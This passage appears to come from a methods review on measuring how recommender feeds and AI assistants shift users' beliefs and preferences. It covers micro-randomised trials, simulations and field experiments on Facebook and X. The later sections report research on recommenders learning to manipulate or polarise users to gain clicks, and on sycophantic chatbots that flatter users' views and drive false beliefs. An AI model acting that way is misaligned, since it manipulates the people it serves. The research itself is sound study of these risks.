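A *micro-randomised trial* randomises what the system does each time it could act. HeartSteps, the trial of prompts to be more active, followed 37 people for six weeks, with five of these *decision points* a day, or 210 per person. A person was *eligible* unless they were driving, already walking or without a stable connection. People were eligible at about 80% of decision points, and at each of those the app sent a suggestion to walk or stretch with probability 0.6. The *proximal outcome* was the number of steps in the next half hour. The *distal outcome*, which Qian used as a proxy for habit, was the average daily step count in the sixth week.

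For an assistant, a decision point might be the start of a conversation, when the assistant is randomly assigned to mention or omit an argument against the user's view. Someone in a crisis would be ineligible. The proximal outcome could be the user's confidence in a claim that evening, and the distal outcome their confidence three months later. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising single replies within a conversation. This identifies a "local" effect, which is limited to the kinds of history at which the researcher intervenes.

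Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, defined the quantity that researchers now call the *causal excursion effect*. For a yes-or-no treatment at decision point t, it is

E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ].

Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of treatments that the trial randomly assigned before t. Iₜ = 1 means that the person is eligible at t, and Sₜ contains any characteristics the researcher wants to break the results down by, such as stress or time of day. The effect compares two short departures, or excursions, from the trial's policy, one with the treatment at t and one without.

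If the probability of a prompt is constant and the researcher does not break the results down, the estimated effect is the average outcome after eligible decision points with a prompt, minus the average after those without one. For more complicated trials, Boruvka and colleagues weight the observations and subtract the probability of treatment from the treatment indicator. This makes their estimate accurate in large samples even if the model of how outcomes depend on the past is wrong. The usual regressions for repeated measurements lack this guarantee.

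Boruvka and colleagues also define *lagged* effects, on outcomes several decision points later. Their example is a phone programme for students who drink and smoke. A suggestion to do something else might have little effect in the afternoon, but the student might follow it that evening. A lagged effect averages over the treatments the lottery gives in between. Because excursion effects depend on the lottery's odds, Boruvka and colleagues advise researchers always to report those odds with the estimate.

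### The long-term effect of one prompt

Qian's *distal causal excursion effect* replaces the proximal outcome with one measured at the end of the study. Let D be the trial's policy, and let D(t, 1) and D(t, 0) be the same policy except that at decision point t it always treats eligible people, or never does. The effect is

τ(t) = E[Y(D(t, 1)) − Y(D(t, 0))].

If pₜ is the probability of treatment for an eligible person given their history, the trial's data identify this effect as

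τ(t) = E[Iₜ × (Aₜ / pₜ − (1 − Aₜ) / (1 − pₜ)) × Y].

In HeartSteps, this means multiplying the final step count by 1/0.6 for someone who got the prompt, by −1/0.4 for someone who was eligible but did not get it, and by 0 for someone ineligible, then averaging over everyone. The result includes all of the prompt's effects on the final step count, including any that come from changing the person's later eligibility. The proximal effect is conditional on being eligible, so it leaves out changes in eligibility.

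In the tap-water example, users who saw Monday's clip ended up with an average belief of 59.7, and those who did not averaged 53.0, so the distal excursion effect of Monday's clip is 6.7 points. Of these, 2 points come from the clip's direct effect and 4 from the interest it aroused. The remaining 0.7 arises because the feed was more likely to show Wednesday's clip to interested users.

A marginal structural model of HeartSteps would have to describe the average outcome under each of more than 10⁶³ possible sequences of prompts. Assuming that each prompt adds the same amount would make the model manageable, but it would rule out the fatigue and habit formation that the researchers wanted to study. Giving each decision point its own effect takes 210 parameters, and letting every pair of prompts interact takes another 21,945, all estimated from 37 people. Weighting is also impractical, because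 the chance of getting a prompt at every one of some 168 eligible decision points is about 1 in 10³⁷. Qian's approach fixes only one decision and leaves the rest randomised, so each eligible person contributes to the estimate and no weight exceeds 2.5.

Qian estimates that a prompt at the first decision point added 344 steps a day in the sixth week, and that this effect shrank by 3.4 steps with each later decision point. Over the first five weeks, one prompt added 69 steps on average.

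| Estimate | Steps per day in week 6 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | +344 | −74 to 761 |
| Change per decision point | −3.4 | −7.5 to 0.7 |
| Average prompt | +69 | −107 to 245 |

All three intervals include zero, so the finding that earlier prompts had larger long-term effects is only suggestive. Much of the 344-step estimate is probably noise, since one phone notification is unlikely to make people walk that many extra steps a day more than a month later. In a more flexible model, the estimated effect peaked at the end of the first week and reached zero around the end of the second. If the pattern is real, early prompts may have started a habit, while later ones reached people who already had the habit or had stopped paying attention. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) extends the method by splitting a distal effect into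 a part that runs through an intermediate outcome, such as steps soon after the prompt, and a part that does not.

### Why excursion effects do not add up to a policy effect

An excursion changes one decision and leaves the rest of the policy running. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, state that an excursion effect does not compare always treating with never treating. In the tap-water example, the two clips have excursion effects of 6.7 and 3 points, which sum to 9.7. Always showing the clips rather than never showing them adds only 9 points, because the sum counts part of the effect of Wednesday's clip twice.

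The gap can be much larger. In the earlier example, each prompt adds 1 point, but each pair of consecutive prompts subtracts half a point. Over 100 decision points, always prompting would therefore add 50.5 points compared with never prompting. The excursion effects sum to about 80 in a trial that sends prompts 20% of the time, and to about 21 in one that sends them 80% of the time. Both trials estimate their excursion effects correctly, but neither sum equals the effect of switching from never prompting to always prompting.

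HeartSteps is a more absurd case, because multiplying the average of 69 steps by the 175 decision points in the first five weeks would imply that constant prompting adds about 12,000 steps a day. A regulator who wants to compare a feed's effects with those of a newest-first list therefore needs a holdout. Excursion effects are more useful to a designer deciding whether a feed should show a little more or less of something.

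### Trials with language models

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) applied the micro-randomised design to 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. The students practised by talking to patients played by a language model. After each session, the trial randomly assigned them one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether they included AI feedback and in whether students reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The median student was randomised seven times.

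Reflecting on particular remarks with AI feedback raised students' ratings of how much they had learned by 1.29 points on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29), compared with reflecting on the whole session without feedback. But a software bug affected 48% of the decision points in that comparison condition, and students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 practice sessions. The ratings could be biased if students were more likely to rate activities they liked. Students who had done the top-rated activity used strong questions less often in the next session, according to an automated measure. The trial shows that the design works with a language model in a real classroom, but it did not measure a distal outcome or beliefs about the world.

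Apparently nobody has yet published a trial that re-randomises an assistant's behaviour for weeks and then measures a lasting change in belief. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. For 28 days, 54 active participants got daily messages about exercise from one of five systems, some of which used a language model. Participants regularly rated their confidence in their own ability, which is a belief, but the systems used these ratings to tailor messages. Few participants completed the motivation surveys at both the start and the end, and the estimated changes were small and noisy.

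Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied far more people over a much shorter time. Each of 1,500 participants did ten tasks, ranging from dividing money to forecasting the stock market and updating a belief in light of evidence. In each task, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomised, separately for that task, to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. The ordinary AI mostly offered arguments for the user's side, yet it pulled the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together. The sycophantic AI weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured each decision right after the chat and then moved participants to a new subject, so they did not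 estimate the effect of many agreeable chats on the same subject.

Researchers can also randomise a user's history with an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) randomly assigned 420 psychology students to an assistant that argued for the correct answer on either all or none of the first four questions. The same approach could test whether an assistant that is helpful in the first week has more influence in the tenth.

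### How many people a study needs

For a two-group trial with 80% power and a 5% significance test, the number of people needed in each group is about

15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²,

where d is the effect in SD units and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and the same measure taken at the start. A single chatbot trial produced effects as different as 0.36 SD and 0.034 SD, and these call for studies of very different sizes.

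| Effect to detect | No baseline measure | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 per group | 91 | 44 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 570 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 10,200 | 4,900 |

A baseline measure that correlates 0.8 with the outcome reduces the required sample by almost two thirds, because it accounts for most of the pre-existing differences between people. A correlation that high requires a reliable questionnaire. If 36% of the variation in answers is noise, the correlation cannot exceed 0.64, and detecting an effect of 0.034 SD takes about 8,000 people per group. Averaging several questions about the same belief reduces the noise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) proposes using a language model to predict each participant's outcome, then adjusting for the prediction without biasing the estimate.

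Randomising each person repeatedly greatly reduces the number of people a trial needs when researchers also measure the outcome repeatedly. Suppose a reply has an immediate effect of 0.10 SD, each person is randomised 50 times, and half the variation in answers comes from stable differences between people. By the same arithmetic, the trial needs about 31 people, compared with 3,140 if it randomises each person once. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025) gives a more careful sample-size formula for trials with several options, also for proximal outcomes.

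When a belief is measured only once, at the end, randomising each person many times gives a less precise estimate of the total effect than a two-group trial. If a coin toss decides whether a person gets each of 50 treatments, about 95% of people get between 18 and 32 of them, so people differ little in how many they get. A two-group trial compares people who got all 50 with people who got none. Even if the effects simply add up, estimating their total from the coin tosses takes 50 times as many people. For a total effect of 0.36 SD, that means about 12,100 people instead of 242.

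### A feasible study of an assistant

These numbers suggest combining fixed groups, for the cumulative effect, with coin tosses, for the immediate one. Suppose participants spend half an hour twice a week for 12 weeks on a question without a settled answer, such as whether their town should allow taller buildings. A lottery at the start assigns each person to one of three groups of about 710:

- The first group uses a search engine with AI answers turned off.
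- The second uses an assistant with memory, running on a fixed version of a language model.
- The third uses the same assistant, but a coin toss before each conversation decides whether its instructions tell it to raise the best argument against the user's view.

Everyone rates several claims about each question at the start, after 12 weeks, and three months after that. The wording could follow *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which people rated their "level of confidence that this statement is true" from 0% to 100%. Mixing the claims with unrelated ones would make the purpose harder to guess.

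The main outcome should be how far people move towards or away from the side they started on. If an assistant agrees with everyone, supporters and opponents of taller buildings move in opposite directions, and the average belief may not change. People with extreme initial ratings tend to give milder ones later whatever the assistant does, but this affects all groups equally.

With a baseline correlation of 0.8 and 20% of participants dropping out, comparing the first two groups could detect a cumulative effect of 0.10 SD. If the assistant adds 0.05 SD a week and half of the accumulated shift carries over from each week to the next, the total after 12 weeks would be 0.10 SD. If 90% carries over, it would be 0.36 SD. The survey three months later would help distinguish how much of the shift persists from how much the assistant adds each week, provided the researchers asked participants what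 they had used in the meantime.

The third group would also rate the relevant claims the day after each conversation. About 570 people finishing 24 conversations each would provide about 13,700 randomised conversations, enough to detect an immediate effect of roughly 0.03 SD if half the variation in answers is stable. The other two groups would answer the same daily questions to keep the groups comparable.

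The study would not detect a cumulative effect as small as 0.034 SD. An assistant company could test for an effect of that size by running the first two groups with about 6,100 of its own users in each.

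## Simulations and learned models of preference change

A trial can only measure a system that already exists. A company choosing among ten ranking algorithms wants to know beforehand how each would change its users, but it can't run a year-long trial of every one, especially any it suspects is harmful. Researchers therefore model how preferences change and test policies on simulated users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on live platforms observe users only briefly and need the platform's permission, while simulations can cover long periods but rely on assumptions that may not hold for real people.

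### Inferring preferences from past choices

In most simulations, the researcher writes the rule for how users change. Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn this rule from a log of the slates users saw and the items they picked. They represent each item as a list of numbers x, such as how much crime and how much cookery a clip contains, and a user's preferences as a matching list u. The value of an item to the user is x·u, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Someone with preferences (2, 1) gets a value of 2 from a pure crime clip and 1 from a pure cookery clip.

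Preferences are one part of the user's hidden internal state, which also includes anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects the feed to show next. Logs don't record this state, so Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from picks by assuming a *choice model*, a formula for how likely a user is to pick each item. In their model, the probability of picking an item is proportional to e^(β x·u), where β measures how consistently people pick what they value most. With β = 1, the person above picks the crime clip over the cookery clip 73% of the time.

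The network takes the slates a user has been shown and the items they picked, and estimates their current preferences. The choice model uses that estimate to predict the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the logged picks. Because the log doesn't contain users' true preferences, the network learns whichever preferences would explain the picks if the choice model were right.

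Forecasting preferences under a new policy then takes five steps.

1. Give the network the user's real history and get an estimate of their preferences.
2. Let the new policy choose the next slate.
3. Draw a simulated pick, using the estimated preferences and the choice model.
4. Add the slate and the pick to the history, and repeat until the chosen date.
5. Run the whole simulation many times and average the results.

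The forecast starts from users as they are today. If the current feed has already pushed some of them to an extreme, the forecast may show little further change, and a designer could miss that the new policy would have pushed them there too. Carroll and colleagues therefore separately reconstruct what users would be like now if the new policy had run from the beginning. For a woman who joined in January, a forecast made in June covers the months after June, while a reconstruction replays January to June. One network estimates her January preferences from her later choices, and another simulates her from there under the new policy. The reconstruction is less accurate than it could be because her starting preferences are the only part of her internal state it carries over.

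### Natural and safe shifts

A designer who can forecast preference changes must still decide which ones to avoid. Carroll and colleagues list a few *safe shifts* that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag any policy whose effects differ a lot from these, rather than trying to define bad changes. One candidate is no change from a user's initial preferences. Another is the *natural shift*, ideally how preferences would develop if the user could see and take in all the available content. Since nobody can do that, they use the change that would occur under a recommender that shows random slates.

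They measure the distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

where xₜ is the item the user picks under the policy, uₜ is the user's preferences under the policy, and uₜ(safe) is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. If a user values a crime clip at 2 but would have valued it at 0.5 after months of random slates, the clip adds 1.5 to D. The measure misses changes that don't affect the items people pick. If the feed also destroyed the user's liking for cookery but showed only crime, D would not register the loss.

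Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They represented preferences as directions on a circle. Users started near 130°, but their choices were most predictable when their preferences were near 270°, with a smaller peak near 80°, so a policy could gain engagement by moving users to 270°. A *myopic* policy maximised engagement with the next slate only. Another used *reinforcement learning*, learning by trial and error to maximise total reward over many steps. Penalised versions of both were also rewarded for items that users would have valued under their initial or natural preferences. The distances below are differences between the averages that Carroll and colleagues report.

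| Policy | Engagement | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic policy but moved users' preferences about twice as far. It concentrated preferences near 270°, while under random slates they drifted towards 80°. The penalty removed most of the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%. The negative distance means that users would have valued the items they chose even more under their initial preferences.

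These figures rely on the simulated users' true rules of change, which a real company would not know. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network instead, the penalised policy still scored as safer, but the unpenalised one looked safer than it was. For a reinforcement-learning policy trained entirely on the network's simulated users, the true distance from the natural shift was 8.2 and the network's estimate was 5.0.

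Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning policy would gain by changing its users, so the large shift they found under that policy is not evidence about real feeds. Their more useful result is that a network trained only on the slates shown and users' picks could detect the shift at all.

### What the method assumes beyond the g-formula

The forecast closely resembles the parametric g-formula, with a neural network as the model of users, and it also requires sequential exchangeability. But nobody measures the outcome here, whereas users in the tap-water example reported their beliefs in a survey, so the outcome has to be inferred using the choice model.

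This matters because different preferences can produce the same picks. Suppose that after three months on a feed, users pick crime over cookery 88% of the time instead of 73%. If β is still 1, the gap between the values they place on the two has doubled from 1 to 2. But if β has risen to 2, the gap is still 1, and users are just picking their favourite more consistently. Both explanations fit the log equally well. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up under a moderately wrong choice model, and that a wrong model often predicted picks less accurately, which would help researchers notice it. But comparing predictive accuracy can't separate explanations that predict identical picks. Researchers might be able to separate them by asking a sample of users how much they want each kind of clip.

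The network also has to predict how people respond to sequences of slates that no earlier policy produced. The g-formula has the same weakness when positivity fails, but with a neural network the problem can go unnoticed because the network still outputs a prediction. Prediction was fairly easy in the test because, in half of the training log, the feed showed the random policy's slate 80% of the time. A platform that had never shown random slates would have little basis for estimating natural shifts.

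Estimating what would have happened to one person had their past been different requires further assumptions, because a randomised experiment can check the g-formula's averages but not a single person's unobserved outcome.

### Rules taken from psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that models of how users' preferences change should start from effects psychologists have observed. They criticise Carroll and colleagues for basing simulated users on an economic theory that people adopt whatever preferences are convenient, without discussing whether the theory applies to recommenders. Their own models turn three well-known psychological effects into rules.

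| Effect | Rule | If the feed always shows the user's predicted favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | Preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown | They settle on that item |
| Operant conditioning: people return to what rewarded them | Preferences move towards an item that beats the user's recent average and away from one that falls short | Interest rises, collapses and rises again |
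| Hedonic adaptation: pleasure fades back to its usual level | Preferences move a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline, whatever the feed shows | They return to the baseline |

The size of these effects depends on the circumstances. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra viewing of an invented product raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

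The rules make different, testable predictions. Suppose interest in crime clips runs from 0 to 1, and each clip moves it a tenth of the way to 1. Under mere exposure, ten clips raise a new user's interest from 0 to 0.65. If the user then deletes the app, their interest stays at 0.65 under mere exposure alone but gradually falls back under hedonic adaptation, so a survey some months later would help distinguish the two. Curmei and colleagues include such a comparison with real data in their method but did not carry it out. They also know of no psychological evidence for the swings that their operant-conditioning rule predicts, so that rule may be wrong.

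Long simulations are especially sensitive to the rule chosen for how preferences change, because rules that fit a short record equally well can make very different predictions after hundreds of clips. For example, a shift that persists fully and one that fades slowly look alike in the first weeks. Curmei and colleagues reject an earlier model because it predicted that interest would grow without limit, but many rules under which interest levels off would fit a short record equally well.

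Their simulations also show why engagement and variety are poor substitutes for measuring preferences. They designed a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. Under mere exposure, it continually changed what users liked, and so achieved more engagement and more variety than the policy that best balances the two for users with fixed tastes.

### A recommender that assumes fixed tastes

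In the model that Lankireddy and colleagues analysed, users' tastes drift according to a rule much like mere exposure, but the recommender assumes that tastes are fixed. The recommender is a *bandit*, an algorithm that learns from the response to each recommendation and balances trying new items against repeating ones that seem to work. It shows each item with probability proportional to e^(a × predicted appeal). At a = 0 it recommends at random, and at high values of a it nearly always shows the item with the highest predicted appeal.

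A feed with two kinds of clip illustrates the effect of a. Crime clips are at +1, cookery clips are at −1, and a user's taste can lie anywhere in between. If a is 0.5, the only resting point is 0, so everyone ends up liking both equally, whatever they liked at the start. If a is 2, users tend to settle near +0.96 or −0.96, where the feed shows them one kind of clip 98% of the time. Which kind depends partly on their initial taste and partly on chance in the first few recommendations.

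At every equilibrium, the bandit's estimate of the user's taste is exactly right. A company that checked only prediction accuracy would see it improve and might conclude that the algorithm had discovered what people wanted, even if it had largely created those wants.

Users in these models passively absorb whatever they see. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends these models to users who react to the recommender and calculates how far opinions drift under different policies in the short and long run.

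### Why long-horizon training can reward changing users

A recommender that maximises clicks over many visits can get more of them by making its users easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, citing studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

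One simulated user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The trained policy tested this user's tastes for a while, then showed mostly right-wing posts. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user by then clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they liked.

Showing this user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses an expected 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 clicks. With 22 posts to go, the policy more than recovers those clicks if the click rate on left-wing posts rises from 40% to more than 51% as a result. With 292 posts to go, a lasting rise to 41% would be enough. A myopic policy would never give up the 2.4 clicks, because it isn't rewarded for later clicks.

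Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that is *learnable*, because changing users would increase the reward, and tampering that a policy *exploits*. A policy exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change users. Researchers can switch off that influence and retrain the policy in a simulation, but not with real users. They therefore could not tell from unusual recommendations alone why a real feed made them.

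The simulation shows that a standard learning algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that one exists on any real platform. For a real platform's recommender to learn one, opposing posts would have to raise users' click rates by enough, and for long enough, and the training would have to detect the gain among everything else that affects clicks. Even in the simulation, the gain was small. A simple policy that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the best source got about as many clicks, yet repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarising strategy.

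Making a recommender myopic, so that it is rewarded only for immediate results, may not stop it from learning to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and adds one point in the next round. An algorithm rewarded only for the current round should not cooperate, and simple ones didn't. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of an algorithm at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, because algorithms that happened to cooperate built up higher scores and were copied.

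Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. They stress that they built the influence on users into the simulation and tested whether the training method would increase it. Moving the algorithms between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news simulation. A company that tries several myopic rankers and keeps the one with the highest use after a month is selecting rankers in much the same way as population-based training does.

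### Simulated users built from language models

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires while talking to a chatbot that tends to confirm what the user already thinks. The more sycophantic the chatbot, the more often the user spiraled, meaning they became at least 99% sure of something false. A chatbot that made up facts without regard to the user's views also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer, because its errors did not follow the user's messages. This is a good use of simulation, because one example is enough to refute the idea that careful reasoning always protects people. Measuring how often real users spiral requires experiments and usage data.

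Other researchers replace the equations with a language model that reads a description of a person and responds to recommendations or arguments as that person. They no longer have to write a rule for how people change, but the simulation then relies on a rule implicit in the model that nobody has inspected, and comparisons with people have found serious errors.

Simulated users accept recommendations too readily. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites evidence that they accept most film recommendations whatever their stated tastes, while real users reject nearly half. Suppose each accepted film moves a person's taste 2% of the remaining distance towards it. After 30 recommendations of similar films, a real user who accepts 55% of them would have moved 28% of the way, and a simulated user who accepts 90% would have moved 42%. The simulation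 would overstate the shift by half even if its rule for how tastes change were correct.

The descriptions of simulated users also have unintended effects. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators that specify a person's tastes separately from how active they are. The activity setting should affect only how long the simulated person browses, but it also changed what they liked, which distorted measures of satisfaction. A researcher comparing two feeds could mistake this distortion for an effect of the feeds.

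In the most direct test, which concerns beliefs, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded how 391 people changed their views after reading messages from others, and gave each person a simulated counterpart with the same demographic details and personality traits. All the language models tested differed from people in three systematic ways. Without a participant's initial belief, the models could not predict the final one at all. This is a particular problem for long simulations, because each round starts from the beliefs the previous round produced. Even if the first round starts from real survey answers, the simulated beliefs drift away from realistic ones, so later rounds start from inaccurate beliefs.

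Platforms are well placed to test both kinds of model because they already run randomised comparisons of feeds. A researcher could train a model on data from before a comparison, predict how far apart the two groups' preferences would be at the end, and then survey both groups to check the prediction. If a model's predictions were accurate for several past policies, its predictions for a similar new policy would deserve some trust.

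## Field experiments on recommender feeds

Since 2020, researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of users for periods of one week to six months, and then asked them about politics. These trials usually randomise each user to a feed only once, so comparing the groups at the end gives the feed policy's cumulative effect over that period without g-methods.

Most of the trials measure *affective polarization*, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

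### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest trials came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the concern that people hear too much from their own political side. The trial followed 23,377 American Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Half got a feed that gave a lower rank to everything from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The other half kept Facebook's usual ranking, which was the reference policy.

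Like-minded sources supplied 36% of the treated group's feed, compared with 54% of the control group's, but the treatment hardly changed people's attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues had chosen eight measures in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight.

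One reason may be that the treatment removed very little political content. Politics made up about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw. At that rate, a user who saw the control group's average of 267 posts a day would see about 19 political ones, perhaps 10 of them from like-minded sources. Cutting those 10 by a third would remove three or four posts a day. Users also partly compensated by engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw.

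Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, made a more drastic change by replacing the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first ones for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms, and the trial found no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. This null result is hard to interpret because the newest-first feeds changed what people saw in ways that could have had opposite effects on attitudes. They showed more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms but less uncivil content on Facebook.

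In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking during the study. These changes altered the reference policy, though they did not bias the comparison between the groups, because the trial assigned users at random and followed the groups over the same weeks. Suppose Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people 0.10 SD more hostile than a newest-first feed does, while the emergency version makes them only 0.03 SD more hostile. A trial run under the emergency version would correctly estimate that version's effect as 0.03 SD, but this would understate the effect of the ordinary ranking. The same caution applies to the trial of like-minded sources, which took place on Facebook during the same election.

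The participants had also used Facebook before the trial, many of them for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the effects of that earlier use. They found no sign that the treatment worked differently on people who had joined more recently. This is only weak evidence that earlier use didn't affect the results, because someone with four years of ranked feeds and someone with twelve may both have already changed as much as they ever would.

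### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This amounted to two experiments, one on users who had already chosen the newest-first feed (1,206 of the 4,965 who completed the final survey) and one on users who started on the ranked feed (3,759).

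Among people who started on a newest-first feed, turning the algorithm on moved views about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among people who started on the ranked feed, turning the algorithm off moved those views only 0.02 SD in the same direction (the reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06). If turning the algorithm off had undone the effect of turning it on, the second estimate would have been close to −0.12.

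The raw percentages show the same pattern.

| | Newest-first throughout | Newest-first, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then newest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

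The first column differs from the other three. People who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks reached about the same level as those who had been using it all along, but people who switched off it for seven weeks did not move back.

Potential outcomes make clear why the off-switch experiment could miss a large effect. Write Y(a, b) for a person's views if they had feed a before the trial and feed b during it, with R for ranked and N for newest-first. The trial estimated two effects:

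- turning the algorithm on, E[Y(N, R) − Y(N, N)], among people who had chosen newest-first
- turning it off, E[Y(R, N) − Y(R, R)], among people who had not

Switching existing users off a ranked feed does not measure E[Y(R, R) − Y(N, N)], the effect of having had the ranked feed all along instead of never. If the first months on a ranked feed change someone permanently, Y(R, N) equals Y(R, R), and turning the feed off later has no effect, however large the original change was. The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram mostly studied people who had already used a ranked feed, so their null results are compatible with either a lasting effect of earlier use or no effect at all.

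Gauthier and colleagues found a likely mechanism. X's algorithmic feed showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. A newest-first feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so it still shows those activists' posts after people leave the algorithmic feed. The newest-first feeds of people who had spent the trial on the algorithmic feed contained 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts (2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60%.

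This doesn't prove that the followed accounts changed people's views, because the researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed. A trial could test whether the accounts had an effect by turning the algorithm off for everyone and restoring the original list of followed accounts for a random half.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had picked the newest-first feed were older and better educated than the others and used X more often. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may differ in ways the surveys did not measure. Randomising new users when they first join a platform would show whether this explains the asymmetry, since nobody would have chosen a feed yet.

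The shift was mostly among Republicans and independents, and it reflects what X promoted in the summer of 2023. Neither experiment detected a change in party loyalty or affective polarization after seven weeks. For people who turned the algorithm on, the combined estimate was −0.004 SD, with an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 implied by its P value. A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

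### Reranking posts from outside the platform

Turning a platform's algorithm on or off tests only the feeds the platform already offers. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this limit with a browser extension. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. If a post contained at least four of them, the server could move it before the feed appeared.

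The study consisted of two parallel trials in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the treated participants' feeds for seven days, and everyone took a survey the day after.

| | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, on a 100-point scale | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

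The two trials support each other, since opposite treatments had opposite effects. Curiously, adding 23% had an effect about as large as removing 91%, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could easily differ several-fold. Demand effects probably do not explain the results, because three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

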